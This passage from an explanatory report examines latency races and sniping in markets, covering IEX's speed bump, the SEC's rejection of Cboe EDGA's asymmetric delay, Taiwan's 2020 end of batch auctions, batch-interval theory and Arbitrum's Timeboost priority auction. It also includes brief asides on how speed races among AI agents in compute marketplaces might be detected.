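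Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, studied public data on four American shares from December 2023 to December 2025. About a quarter of the events in the order book came too soon after the previous event to be a reaction to it. Many of these were probably races, but they warn that others were coincidences and that public data show only the winners. This figure is not comparable with the one-fifth figure for London, which is a share of trading, because nearly all the events they counted were firms posting or withdrawing quotes.

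Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, had the same difficulty with more than a year of data on a Chicago future that follows the Nasdaq-100 share index. The exchange often processed transactions less than a microsecond apart, but Maciejewski leaves open why the orders arrived so close together. Without records of failed attempts, a burst of orders could be a race or just a busy moment.

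Research on cryptocurrency suggests that the prize may not stay constant in every market. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines a two-step arbitrage. On Binance, a large exchange, the typical delay between the steps fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10. Profits per opportunity fell too, whereas between Chicago and New York they had held steady as trading got faster. None of these later studies repeats the London calculation with a full record of failed attempts, so the best estimate of the prize still rests on nine weeks of data from 2015.

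### Detecting a race among AI agents

The London method works for any kind of trader, so it could detect a race among AI agents on any venue that records refused requests as well as successful ones. Duplicate transactions on a blockchain can provide similar evidence.

A marketplace that rents out computing power might have one machine left at an attractive price. Three agents request it, and two are too late. If the marketplace takes 150 milliseconds to announce that the machine has gone, and the fastest agent takes 50 milliseconds to respond, requests that arrive within 200 milliseconds of the first cannot be reactions to it. One such cluster is weak evidence of a race, since three agents may happen to want a machine at once. If clusters occur far more often than chance would produce, and the winning margins shrink from month to month, the agents are probably competing on speed.

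The marketplace operator would also need to know who runs each agent. Aquilina and colleagues treated separate trading desks as competitors even if they belonged to the same firm, which is reasonable when a firm has a handful of desks. But under that method, a company that sent fifty copies of one agent after the same machine would look like fifty competitors. Valuing the race would also be harder than in London, because a rented machine may have no market price ten seconds later.

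Venues and regulators have to decide in advance to keep such records. As far as Aquilina and colleagues knew in 2021, most financial regulators did not collect failed messages, and exchanges kept them inconsistently.

It also matters where a venue records messages. Since 2020, Eurex has let firms start sending a message before they have read all the incoming news, then redirect it to a discard address if the news is uninteresting. The exchange's network drops these messages before they reach the trading system and does not treat them as orders. A log of orders would not include them, but Deutsche Börse can count them at the switches where traffic enters its network.

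## IEX: slowing orders down, and why exchanges keep the race

Large stock exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, as Budish, Lee and Shim observe in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024). A few exchanges have instead kept the order book and added a speed bump. The best-known speed bump is at the Investors Exchange (IEX) in the United States. IEX delays every order and cancellation by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond, before it reaches the computer that matches trades.

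Most of the delay comes from a coil of optical fibre. IEX's *The Speed Bump* gives the coil's length as 44 miles, up from 38 before the exchange moved its main data centre in 2024. Price data from other exchanges bypass the coil. According to the Darden School of Business's *Innovations for Fairer Markets*, IEX needs about 300 microseconds to learn of a price change elsewhere and update its orders, and the other 50 microseconds of the delay are a safety margin.

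### One price change under three rules

IEX designed the delay for pegged orders, whose prices the exchange adjusts automatically to follow the best price in the whole market. IEX's *Breaking Down M-Peg and D-Peg* gives an example in which the best offer to buy a share falls from $10.00 to $9.99.

Suppose two hidden orders to buy at $10.00 are waiting on IEX when this price change happens. An investor's order is pegged to the best offer to buy, and a trading firm's order has a fixed price. A sniper's order to sell at $10.00 arrives 200 microseconds after the change, and the trading firm's cancellation arrives 10 microseconds later. The table shows when each message would take effect, given these invented arrival times.

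| Microseconds after the price change | No delay | Delay on all incoming messages | Delay on incoming trades only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper's order reaches the book | 200 | 550 | 550 |
| Firm's cancellation reaches the book | 210 | 560 | 210 |
| IEX reprices the pegged order | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Pegged order | Sniped | Safe | Safe |
| Fixed-price order | Sniped | Sniped | Safe |

A delay on all messages still leaves the sniper 10 microseconds ahead of the trading firm. The pegged order avoids being sniped only because IEX reprices it without sending a message through the coil. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, likewise said in the Federal Register in 2020 that the speed bump alone did nothing to protect orders at fixed prices.

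If the delay applies only to incoming trades, the firm's cancellation reaches the exchange before the sniper's order. This asymmetric speed bump protects any quote, pegged or not, as long as its owner reacts less than 350 microseconds after the fastest sniper.

### Letting the exchange move the quote

IEX protects some fixed-price orders while still delaying everyone. A share's price usually changes on one exchange after another within a fraction of a second, so the first few changes can show that the rest are coming. IEX uses a formula to detect this pattern and trigger a warning, which lasts two milliseconds or until the price changes. When the warning is triggered, the exchange moves participating orders one tick (usually one cent) away from the price that is expected to change.

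The SEC approved this type of order in 2020, and Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trading firm, challenged the decision in court and lost. IEX had shown that 24% of its trading took place in the 0.007% of the day when the warning was on, a total of less than two seconds. Such a concentration is hard to explain without traders who can time their orders very precisely, though ordinary trades may also bunch at these moments because heavy buying or selling can move prices.

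IEX opened an options exchange in October 2026, according to OCC (2026), which clears American options trades. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. A stock can have hundreds or thousands of different options, so one change in its price can make that many quotes outdated at once. Firms can choose to have IEX cancel or reprice their quotes to protect them from this.

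Citadel went to court again. Its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The firm also said that ordinary investors might trade most actively at the moments when IEX moves quotes. In *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), Judge Rosenbaum replied for the appeals court that Citadel had offered no evidence of this. IEX's data suggested that the rule would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the day on average, though for up to 0.2% in certain options.

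The court asked only whether the SEC had decided reasonably. Its ruling does not establish that IEX Options will narrow spreads, and the exchange had no trading data because it had not yet opened.

### Delaying only incoming trades

Regulators have been warier of delays that apply only to some orders. The Chicago Stock Exchange, a small exchange losing business, proposed to hold incoming trades for 350 microseconds and let cancellations through immediately. Markets Media reports that it chose the same length as IEX in part to stop latency arbitrage. Larger exchanges opposed the plan. The New York Stock Exchange's owner then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

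In 2019 another American exchange, Cboe EDGA, proposed delaying incoming trades by up to four milliseconds. It based this figure on the route from Chicago to New Jersey, which takes about 4 milliseconds by microwave and 7.75 by ordinary fibre. The delay would cancel out the advantage that traders using microwave links have over firms quoting on EDGA.

Critics objected that the delay would also let those firms withdraw quotes before genuine investors could trade on them. Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges each offer 1,000 at $10.02. The investor's broker sends an order to each exchange, timed to arrive together. Two of the orders trade immediately, but EDGA delays the third. News of the two trades takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so the firm quoting on EDGA has more than 3.6 milliseconds left to withdraw its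 offer and post a higher one. The investor pays more for the last 1,000 shares or goes without them, even though nobody was sniping. Traders call this quote fading.

EDGA replied that quoting firms would not be able to see the delayed order and that prices were stable after most trades, so the firms would usually have no reason to withdraw their quotes. It argued that firms that no longer feared snipers would compete by offering better prices, and that a meaningful part of their savings would reach investors. EDGA conceded that only trying the delay would show whether firms would pass on their savings.

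The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020. American law requires an exchange to show that a new rule does not discriminate unfairly, and *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) concluded that EDGA had not done so. EDGA supplied data on six securities without explaining why it chose them, and did not estimate how much of its trading involved signals from Chicago. It also wanted to delay trades in every share, including those with no related future in Chicago. The plan would have protected quoting firms without requiring them to offer better prices in return. The SEC based its decision on missing evidence and did not find that asymmetric delays always harm investors.

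The best evidence on that question comes from Canada, where the exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds on incoming trades in 2015. One academic study, which critics of EDGA cited to the SEC, found that quote fading rose by 46% on average. A study by the Bank of Canada and an industry regulator found no evidence of harm to the market as a whole, although one critic noted that it found higher trading costs for some investors. This evidence supports the objection about fading more strongly than the claim of wider damage.

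The effects of a delay depend on its length. In the 3,000-share example, a delay of 350 microseconds would leave the quoting firm between 9 and 165 microseconds to react to trades on the other exchanges. That is much less time than under EDGA's proposal, but the shorter delay would also give less protection against snipers with a faster route from Chicago.

### What venues adopted, and with what effect

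Symmetric delays have spread further. The New York Stock Exchange argued that IEX's delay was unfair, then proposed the same 350-microsecond delay for its smaller sister exchange, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reports. In currency trading, the platform ParFX added a random delay of 20 to 80 milliseconds to all orders. Its competitor EBS began to batch orders over random intervals of one to three milliseconds.

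The measured effects at IEX are mostly favourable. IEX cites research by Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, who found that after IEX became a full exchange in 2016, market quality improved in shares where it already handled a large part of the trading. Zhu (2022), in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, found larger improvements in volatile shares, where quotes go out of date more often. Zhu also found that NYSE American's delay, which was also 350 microseconds, had a very different effect because of a few differences in design.

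By the third quarter of 2026, IEX handled more than 4% of all American share trading and about 8.5% of trading on exchanges, according to OCC. That makes it a viable business, but most trading still takes place elsewhere.

### Why exchanges gain from the race

Budish, Lee and Shim trace the large exchanges' reluctance to how they make money. An investor can buy the same share on any American exchange, and regulations make it easy to find the best price among them. If one exchange raises its trading fee, orders go to another. In 2015 the average fee was only one cent per hundred shares for each side of a trade.

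Selling speed is much more profitable than charging trading fees, because a fast connection to Nasdaq is useless for sniping on the New York Stock Exchange, and only Nasdaq can rent out space beside its own computers. The three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million in 2015 from fast data, connections and computer space, several times their income from trading fees. Budish, Lee and Shim estimated the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by extrapolating from past growth.

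The model extends the earlier model of sniping to include several exchanges and some investors who have private information. Each exchange chooses between an order book and batch auctions and sets its fees. Trading firms then decide where to buy speed, and trading begins. The outcome depends on how many exchanges choose batch auctions.

If none does, trading fees fall to zero, and the exchanges earn their income from part of the snipers' prize. They cannot take all of it, because a fast firm can move its quotes to a rival exchange that charges less for speed. With M exchanges and N fast firms, the exchanges together collect less than M/((M − 1)(N − 1)) of the prize. With three exchanges and six firms, they collect less than 30%, and the firms keep the rest.

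If one exchange switches to batch auctions, firms quoting there no longer need to charge for the risk of being sniped. Its spread is narrower, so all trading moves to it, and it can charge a fee almost as large as the cost it has removed. With N firms, it earns more than (N − 1)/N of the old prize, so with six firms it earns more than five sixths.

If a second exchange copies the first one's design, the two compete until their trading fees fall to zero. Neither can sell traders a speed advantage, so both end up worse off than before either switched.

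To see how this discourages adoption, suppose that the snipers' prize is $100 million a year and each of three exchanges earns $9 million of it by selling speed. An exchange that switched alone would earn $84 million a year until a rival copied it, and nothing afterwards. At an interest rate of 5%, with income arriving at the start of each year, $9 million a year forever is worth $189 million today. Switching would be worth $164 million if the exchange had two years alone, and $240 million if it had three. The exchange would therefore lose by switching if it expected rivals to copy it within two years.

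In general, the exchanges can all keep the order book if, for each of them,

*rD* ≤ *S*.

Here *D* is what the exchange would earn each year as the only one with batch auctions, and *S* is its current yearly income from speed. *r* is the share of the value of all future income that would arrive before rivals copied the auctions. In the example, rivals take two years to do so, which makes *r* about 0.093 and *rD* $7.8 million, less than the $9 million from speed.

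The condition allows the race to last but doesn't guarantee it. It also indicates that the exchanges most likely to abandon the race are those that earn little from speed. An exchange that earned only $3 million a year from speed would give up $63 million in present value, and a single year as the only exchange to abandon the race would more than make up for that loss. The record fits this prediction reasonably well, since the Chicago Stock Exchange had very little income from speed and IEX was a newcomer.

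A newcomer has no such income to lose, but it must pay to enter. IEX is estimated to have raised more than $100 million before the SEC approved it as an exchange. The risk of rejection adds to the cost. For example, if an application costs $50 million and has an even chance of approval, it is worth making only if an approved exchange would gain at least $100 million.

Budish, Lee and Shim therefore suggest that regulators encourage an exchange to introduce a new design. Regulators could ban rivals from copying it for a time, as American regulators already do for some drugs without patents, or make approval cheaper and more predictable. A rough calculation suggests that one or two years of protection might be enough. In the model, requiring every exchange to use batch auctions would also end the race, but encouragement would leave exchanges free to choose.

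The weakest part of the theory is its forecast that a single batch exchange would win all the trading. IEX does not test this forecast cleanly, because it removes only some sniping. The forecast also assumes that orders flow effortlessly to the best price. American rules currently encourage this by forbidding an exchange to trade at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. The SEC has proposed abolishing that rule, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*, and *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that changes could come in early 2027. Without the rule, a new exchange with better prices might find it harder to attract orders.

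### Fast traders follow slow ones

Wah, Hurd and Wellman, in *Strategic Market Choice* (2015), studied what happens when traders must commit to one market. They simulated trading with simple programs that set prices at random within a chosen range around their estimate of an asset's value. The programs did not learn, though AI agents might.

Twenty-one fast traders and 21 slow ones each chose between a continuous market and one that held an auction every 100 time steps. Fast traders returned to the market every 250 steps on average and slow ones every 500, so a slow trader's order was more likely to be out of date. Each trader also chose among six pricing strategies in either market. Some background traders stayed in each market so that neither was ever empty. The researchers ran thousands of simulations in four settings and looked for equilibria.

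Fast traders followed the slow traders, who tried to avoid them. In one setting, when the other fast traders were in the continuous market, the batch market was a fast trader's best choice in 93% of cases if all the slow traders were there, and in none if they were all in the continuous market. When the other slow traders were split evenly between the two markets, the batch market was a slow trader's best choice in 90% of cases if all the fast traders were in the continuous market, but in only 37% if they were all in the batch market. When the batch market had enough background traders, slow traders generally preferred it wherever the fast ones went.

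Every equilibrium that Wah and colleagues found had fast and slow traders in the same market. All four settings had an equilibrium with everyone in the batch market, and three also had one with everyone in the continuous market. In each of those three, slow traders earned more on average under batching. In one, batching raised slow traders' total gain from 5,887 to 6,353 and lowered fast traders' from 15,355 to 14,697. Combined gains fell slightly, so batching in that setting mainly shifted money from fast traders to slow ones.

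The simulation measures speed by how often traders return and rules out last-moment sniping before an auction, so it is better evidence about where traders go than about microsecond races. Unlike in Budish, Lee and Shim's model, a continuous market in the simulation can keep all its traders even when a batch market is available. The results probably differ because the simulated traders commit to one market for the whole session, whereas investors in the other model can compare exchanges for every order. A new batch market may need enough early users as well as a better design.

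### Selling speed to AI agents

The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could face the same incentives as a stock exchange. Suppose several marketplaces rent out similar computing power, and agents can compare them with almost no effort. Competition would push down the fee on each rental, but each operator would be the only seller of faster connections to its own servers. Its most profitable customers might then be agents racing one another, and a rule that stopped the race would cut its income. If an operator auctions priority, as the blockchain Arbitrum does, its income also depends on how much winning the race is worth.

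People who use or regulate such a marketplace should therefore find out how much of its income comes from speed before they rely on it to stop a race. An operator could limit this conflict of interest by giving every agent the same connection and charging for storage or support instead. This would be easiest before it started selling speed, when it had no income from it to lose.

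## Taiwan: what happened when batch auctions ended

The Taiwan Stock Exchange, one of the 20 largest in the world, used batch auctions for years. Until 23 March 2020 it matched orders every five seconds, and then it switched to continuous matching. If batching protects quotes from snipers, the switch should have removed that protection and made posting quotes more expensive.

The end of batch auctions in Taiwan is the closest thing to a field test of Budish and colleagues' proposal, although the change went in the opposite direction. Nearly all trading in Taiwanese shares happens on one exchange, so traders could not move to a rival in response, as they could in the United States. The evidence comes from real trading by people and by programs that people had designed.

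### The rules before and after

The old auctions were close to what Budish and colleagues recommend. After each auction, the exchange published the volume traded and the unfilled orders at the five best buy prices and the five best sell prices. Traders could submit only limit orders, which specify the worst price the trader will accept.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018) cites the example of other major markets as the reason for the change. The exchange kept auctions at the opening and close. It also slightly modified an existing safeguard so that matching in a share stops for two minutes if the next trade would fall more than 3.5% from the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

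Taiwan introduced three new types of order on the same day as the order book. One was the immediate-or-cancel order, which most snipers used in the London races.

### What happened to trading costs

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) studied the 100 largest companies on the exchange. Because everyone in a batch auction trades at one price, the paper defined the spread as the gap between the lowest offer to sell and the highest offer to buy that the auction left unfilled. If those were NT$10.00 and NT$9.99, the spread was NT$0.01.

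They then split the cost of trading into two parts. Suppose an investor buys a share at NT$100.10 when the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices is NT$100.00, and 15 seconds later the midpoint is NT$100.04. The investor paid NT$0.10 to trade immediately. Of that, the seller lost NT$0.04 when the price rose and kept NT$0.06 to cover its other costs and profit. The NT$0.04 measures adverse selection, the loss to traders who are better informed or faster.

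After the switch, adverse selection rose from 4.66 to 8.43 basis points, while the part of the spread that these sellers and buyers kept fell from 17.73 to 15.07. The total rose from about 22.4 to 23.5.

The pandemic disturbed share prices everywhere in 2020, so Indriawan and colleagues matched each company with a South Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility. South Korea also had an early outbreak and responded similarly. The researchers also left out the worst months, comparing November–January with May–July. Relative to the Korean companies, adverse selection rose by 36%, less than half the raw increase. The other part of the trading cost fell by 11%, and the total cost rose by 5%.

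The rise in adverse selection is better supported than the rise in total trading costs. The 36% increase adds about 1.7 basis points and the 11% decrease removes about 1.9, which together would lower the total slightly. Estimated separately, however, the total rises by about 1.1 basis points. The researchers rescaled each measure before comparing it, so the figures need not add up exactly, but the discrepancy is larger than the estimated increase. Their later abstract, in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), still reports a significant increase in trading costs.

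Adverse selection rose most in the most heavily traded third of the companies, where the theory of sniping predicts the most races. It rose by 39% there, and trading became more expensive. In the least traded third it rose by 33%, but savings elsewhere offset this. Those savings may have come from firms being able to resell shares without waiting for the next auction, or from more competition between firms, but the data could not separate these explanations.

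The data could not identify snipers because they did not include failed orders. Taiwan taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for firms that post quotes. In London, race winners earned only about 0.02% of the value they traded, so the winner of a typical London race would lose money under either tax rate. Either snipers in Taiwan wait for larger price moves, or much of the extra adverse selection came from better-informed traders rather than faster ones.

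Taiwan's trading volume rose by about 6% relative to South Korea's. According to the later abstract, the exchange lost some ordinary trading but gained more arbitrage trading. An exchange that charges for each trade earns more when volume rises, which gives it another reason to prefer an order book.

### Citadel Securities' opposite result

Citadel Securities (2022) concluded that the switch had made trading cheaper. The firm profits from continuous trading, and it later challenged IEX's quote protections in court. Its comparison differs from the academic one in almost every respect.

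| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 largest companies | All listed shares |
| Periods | November 2019–January 2020 and May–July 2020 | The years before and after 23 March 2020 |
| Comparison | Matched South Korean companies | Hong Kong's market as a whole |
| Cost of trading | Up 5% | Down about 5%, without adjusting for Hong Kong |
| Shares on offer | Down 3% at the best price | More than doubled across the five best prices |
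| Volatility | Up 5% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 6% | Up 15% |

Both results for shares on offer can be right, because most of the increase Citadel Securities found was beyond the best price. The extra shares would help investors with large orders. This increase is the strongest part of the firm's case, because Hong Kong's order books did not deepen in the same period even though trading there rose by 80%.

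The evidence on costs is weaker. Citadel Securities used the volatility of prices over two minutes as a stand-in for the spread, because prices bounce between what buyers and sellers offer. But news also moves prices over two minutes. The measure fell by 0.08 basis points. The firm calculated that this saved investors NT$550 million a year, or NT$1.36 billion after allowing for the size of typical orders. Indriawan and colleagues estimated an increase for large companies that is more than ten times the size of the 0.08 basis point fall.

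The disagreement about volume is smaller than it looks. Citadel Securities subtracted Hong Kong's 80% growth from Taiwan's 95% to get 15%. If Taiwan's volume had also grown by 80%, it would have been about 8% lower than it was.

### Better prices, larger losses

The gains from continuous trading are clearest in smaller companies, which the study of the 100 largest left out. Lee, Riccò and Wang examined these in *Frequent Batch Auctions vs. Continuous Trading* (*Journal of Financial Markets*, 2026). According to Aldridge's summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), small and mid-sized companies' shares became more liquid and their prices reflected information better. These shares also earned more than market movements would explain, which suggests that investors valued the change. Large companies' share prices became only marginally more efficient. This fits the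 mixed results of Indriawan and colleagues, who found that one of four efficiency measures improved.

However, individual investors lost more in the same small and mid-sized companies, while fast traders earned more. Such losses can accompany more accurate prices, because a fast trader who accepts an outdated offer brings the share's price closer to its value at the expense of whoever made the offer. Lee and his co-authors still judged continuous trading better overall, according to Chicago Booth Review's *A Market without HFT?* (2023).

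Their evidence on liquidity has not always been consistent. Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite a 2020 version by Riccò and Wang as finding that spreads were lower under batch auctions. The published gains in smaller companies therefore deserve some caution, although spreads are only one aspect of liquidity.

### What else changed in March 2020

The exchange ended batch auctions during a very turbulent week. Foreign investors, who owned about 40% of Taiwanese shares, had sold a net US$16.3 billion of them since January, Taipei Times (2020) reported on the day of the switch. The regulator was also tightening its rules on short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less.

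Every share in Taiwan switched on the same day, so none remained under the old rules for comparison. A comparison with South Korea or Hong Kong can account for shocks that hit both markets, but not for other changes that affected only Taiwan. Indriawan and colleagues got similar results when they included February, March and April, so their choice of months is less likely to explain the result. Including those months does not separate the effect of the order book from the effects of the new order types or the short-selling rules.

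Even without the pandemic, the effect of ending batching would be hard to isolate, because the switch also ended a long wait. Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues use as their main example. Some of the switch's benefits may have come only from ending that wait.

Earlier changes in Taiwan support this possibility. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange shortened the interval in four steps from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall, while trading still ran in batches. An interval of a tenth of a second might have improved the market further while still protecting quotes, but Taiwan went straight from five-second batches to continuous trading.

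Shorter auction intervals did not help everyone, and individual investors were already struggling to keep up before continuous trading began. *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* (2024) covers two of the cuts. After the interval fell from ten seconds to five, individuals priced their orders for large companies' shares more cautiously, and those orders became less likely to trade in the first auction they entered. Institutions priced theirs more aggressively.

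Taiwan still uses five-second batches for odd lots, which are trades smaller than the standard unit and are popular with individual investors. Taipei Times (2026) reported in May that the exchange was considering a shorter cycle. By August the exchange had proposed one second, but the regulator had not yet approved it, according to Taiwan News. The change would let researchers study shorter batches without a simultaneous switch to continuous trading.

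### European auctions that borrow their prices

Europe also has batch auctions, but Markets Media's *ESMA Reviews Periodic Auctions* (2018) describes very short ones that start when a participant triggers them. They became popular after the European Union's 2018 restrictions on dark trading, in which orders stay hidden until they trade. Some in the industry complained that firms could use the auctions to get round the restrictions. By January 2019 the auctions accounted for about 1.5% of European trading.

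The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed these auctions that year. Aldridge reports that it found 99.9% of orders took their prices from elsewhere. About 80% traded at the midpoint of the spread in continuous markets.

The European auctions depend on an order book for their prices, so they cannot show whether batching could replace it. They may still protect slower traders. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links the auctions' growth to lower adverse selection costs, although overall liquidity fell because the restrictions on dark trading reduced it by more than the auctions restored.

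### When a batch hides how many people are buying

Eibelshäuser and Smetak show how private information lets firms overcharge in a batch auction even when they compete.

In their example, a firm offers two shares, and either one or two buy orders will arrive, with equal probability. Some buyers know something the firm does not, so more orders suggest a higher value. Each share is worth 1 if one order arrives and 2 if two do. The firm must set its prices before it knows how many orders will arrive.

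If the firm asks 1 for the first share and 2 for the second, it breaks even. When one order arrives, it sells a share worth 1 for 1, and when two arrive, it sells both shares at the auction price of 2, which is what each is worth. By asking 1.50 for the first share instead, the firm gains 0.50 when one order arrives and still breaks even when two do, for an average profit of 0.25.

A rival is better off not undercutting it. Suppose the rival offers one share at 1.40. If one order arrives, the rival gains 0.40. If two arrive, they go to the offers at 1.40 and 1.50, and both shares sell at 1.50 although they are worth 2, so the rival loses 0.50. On average, it loses 0.05.

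In an order book, the firm would see the first purchase and could raise its price before the second. It can't do this between orders in the same batch auction. The problem grows with the number of orders in each auction, so a five-second batch is more vulnerable than one lasting a tenth of a second. In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model, the order book does better, despite sniping, when trading is busy and private information is common relative to public news.

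As a remedy, they propose letting traders make their offers depend on how many more shares people want to buy than sell in the auction. The firm in the example could offer one share at 1 if there is one buyer, or two shares at 2 each if there are two buyers. In the model, this removes the overcharging and keeps the protection against snipers, though it would make orders more complicated.

### How long a batch should last

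*What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?* (Du and Zhu, 2016) looks for the best interval between auctions without considering sniping. In its model, a large buyer's orders raise the price it pays, so it asks for fewer shares than it wants and returns in later auctions. Frequent auctions encourage this, and fewer useful trades happen in each one. Less frequent auctions lead traders to place larger orders but make everyone wait longer to react to news.

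If news comes at scheduled times, it is best to hold an auction for each release. If it comes unpredictably, auctions should be much more frequent than news, because otherwise traders would often be stuck with shares they no longer want. Du and Zhu estimate that intervals of seconds or even minutes could suit small companies with little news and few investors. The Taiwanese evidence casts some doubt on this estimate, since Lee and his co-authors found that ending five-second batches brought the largest gains in the shares of smaller companies.

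For markets more generally, Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite Du and Zhu's estimate of a couple of auctions per second, and another estimate, based on American data, of about half a second between auctions. Both intervals are far shorter than Taiwan's. But traders are unlikely to agree on an interval. In an earlier version of their paper, *Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions* (2015), Du and Zhu found that fast traders prefer the shortest possible interval, while slow traders tend to prefer a longer one.

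The best interval also depends on which harm the auctions should prevent. Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, rematched a sequence of orders from an order book in batches. With one-second batches, trades and prices were nearly the same as before. One-minute batches made crashes significantly less severe. Real traders would probably change their orders under batching, which this exercise did not allow for. Still, it suggests that an interval long enough to stop a speed race may do little about a crash.

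AI agents could need longer batch intervals than trading firms do, because their speeds may differ by seconds rather than microseconds. Suppose one agent takes two seconds to respond to news and another takes five. As before, we divide the lead by the interval, so the faster agent's three-second lead would matter 60% of the time with five-second batches. Reducing that to 1% would require five-minute batches. That delay would be too long for a stock exchange but probably acceptable in a marketplace that rents out computing power for days at a time.

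## Arbitrum: selling priority to the highest bidder

From April 2025 to September 2026, the blockchain network Arbitrum ran Timeboost, an auction held every minute for the right to go first.

Arbitrum publishes failed attempts along with successful ones, so anyone can observe part of the race. In London, researchers needed a regulator's legal powers to see traders' failed attempts. The Arbitrum evidence comes from a real market in which the competitors were trading bots that people had designed.

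### How bots race on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public record of transactions kept by many computers, with no bank in charge. Ethereum, one of the largest, can run programs, and some of these work as exchanges. Anyone can swap one currency for another at a price the program calculates from the amounts it holds. That price changes only when somebody trades. If ether, Ethereum's currency, rises on an ordinary exchange such as Binance, the program keeps selling it at the old price until a bot buys enough to bring the price up to match. The first bot to buy takes the profit, as a sniper does in an order book.

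Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit someone can make by influencing the order of transactions on a blockchain. Trading against an outdated price is a large source of MEV. Bots also exploit price gaps between two programs on the same blockchain. They race to pay off loans whose collateral has lost value, because whoever repays one gets the collateral at a discount.

Ethereum generally puts the transactions that pay the highest fees first. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Philip Daian and colleagues documented bidding wars in which bots kept raising their fees to get ahead of one another, which they saw as the blockchain version of high-frequency trading races. In 2020 a group called Flashbots introduced sealed bids for bundles of transactions, partly to reduce the open bidding.

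Arbitrum processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records them there in batches. A computer called the sequencer decides the order of transactions, and before Timeboost it handled them first come, first served. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) explains why the resulting race was unusual. Trading firms reach a stock exchange through private cables, but transactions reach Arbitrum's sequencer through public gateways and relays that add random delays, so a slightly faster bot often loses.

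Bots therefore send many copies of the same transaction, like someone buying many raffle tickets. The first copy to arrive takes the profit. The others cancel automatically because the opportunity is gone, but the sender still pays a fee for each. The copies also take up space on the network, which hurts other users. Capponi and Zhu cite research that traced up to half of all fees on some similar networks to bots probing for price gaps in this way.

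### How Timeboost worked

For example, bidding for the round that began at 12:01:00 opened at 12:00:00 and closed at 12:00:45, 15 seconds before the round. Bidders had to deposit money first and could not see each other's bids. The minimum bid was initially 0.001 ether, or about $3 at ether's average price over Timeboost's first year.

The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. If the top two bids were 0.010 and 0.006 ether, the winner paid 0.006. In this kind of auction, a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not how much they pay, so nobody gains by bidding less than the prize is worth to them. A lone bidder paid the minimum price according to Mamageishvili and colleagues in *TimeBoost* (2025), but zero according to Capponi and Zhu.

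From 12:01:00 to 12:02:00, the winner could send transactions through an "express lane", while the sequencer held everybody else's for 200 milliseconds. Apart from that delay, the order was still first come, first served. The winner's transaction would therefore go ahead of a rival's if it arrived 150 milliseconds later, but not if it arrived 250 milliseconds later. When nobody bought the lane, there was no delay.

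Arbitrum's system resembles the asymmetric speed bump that Cboe EDGA proposed, except that Arbitrum exempted the highest bidder from the delay rather than firms withdrawing quotes. Most of the money from the bids went to the Arbitrum DAO, an organisation whose members vote on the network's rules.

### Why a head start reduces racing

In Capponi and Zhu's model, traders compete for an opportunity worth *V*, and each copy costs *C* to send. Without an auction, they compete in the same kind of raffle as the five agents described at the beginning. If *V* is 100 and *C* is 1, each of five traders sends 16 copies and makes an average profit of 4.

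If copies cost half as much, the traders send twice as many, so a marketplace for AI agents that charged nothing for failed requests would have very little to limit how many copies agents send.

Now suppose that one trader has bought a head start of length *T*. Each of its copies may or may not arrive early enough to benefit, and λ measures how quickly copies get through. If the winner of the auction sends *w* copies, the chance that none arrives within the head start is e^(−λ*Tw*). If any does, the winner takes the prize. Otherwise, the ordinary raffle decides. Another trader that sends *k* copies, out of *K* from everyone, therefore expects

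*V* · e^(−λ*Tw*) · *k*/*K* − *Ck*.

Suppose λ*T* is 0.1, so each of the winner's copies has slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of arriving within the head start. Solving the model's equations for the same five traders gives these results.

| | No auction | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from the auction's winner | – | 14.8 |
| Copies from each other trader | 16 | 1.6 |
| Total copies | 80 | 21 |
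| Fees paid for copies | 80 | 21 |
| Auction payment | – | 78 |
| Platform's total income | 80 | 99 |
| Kept by each trader | 4 | 0.1 |

At least one of the auction winner's 14.8 copies arrives within the head start 77% of the time. When none does, the winner still has 70% of the tickets in the raffle, so it wins 93% of the time overall. The other four traders compete for the remaining 7%, which gives them little reason to send copies. After paying for its copies, the winner has 78 more than any of the others, so every trader is willing to bid 78 for the head start. The winner pays that amount and ends up no better off than the losers.

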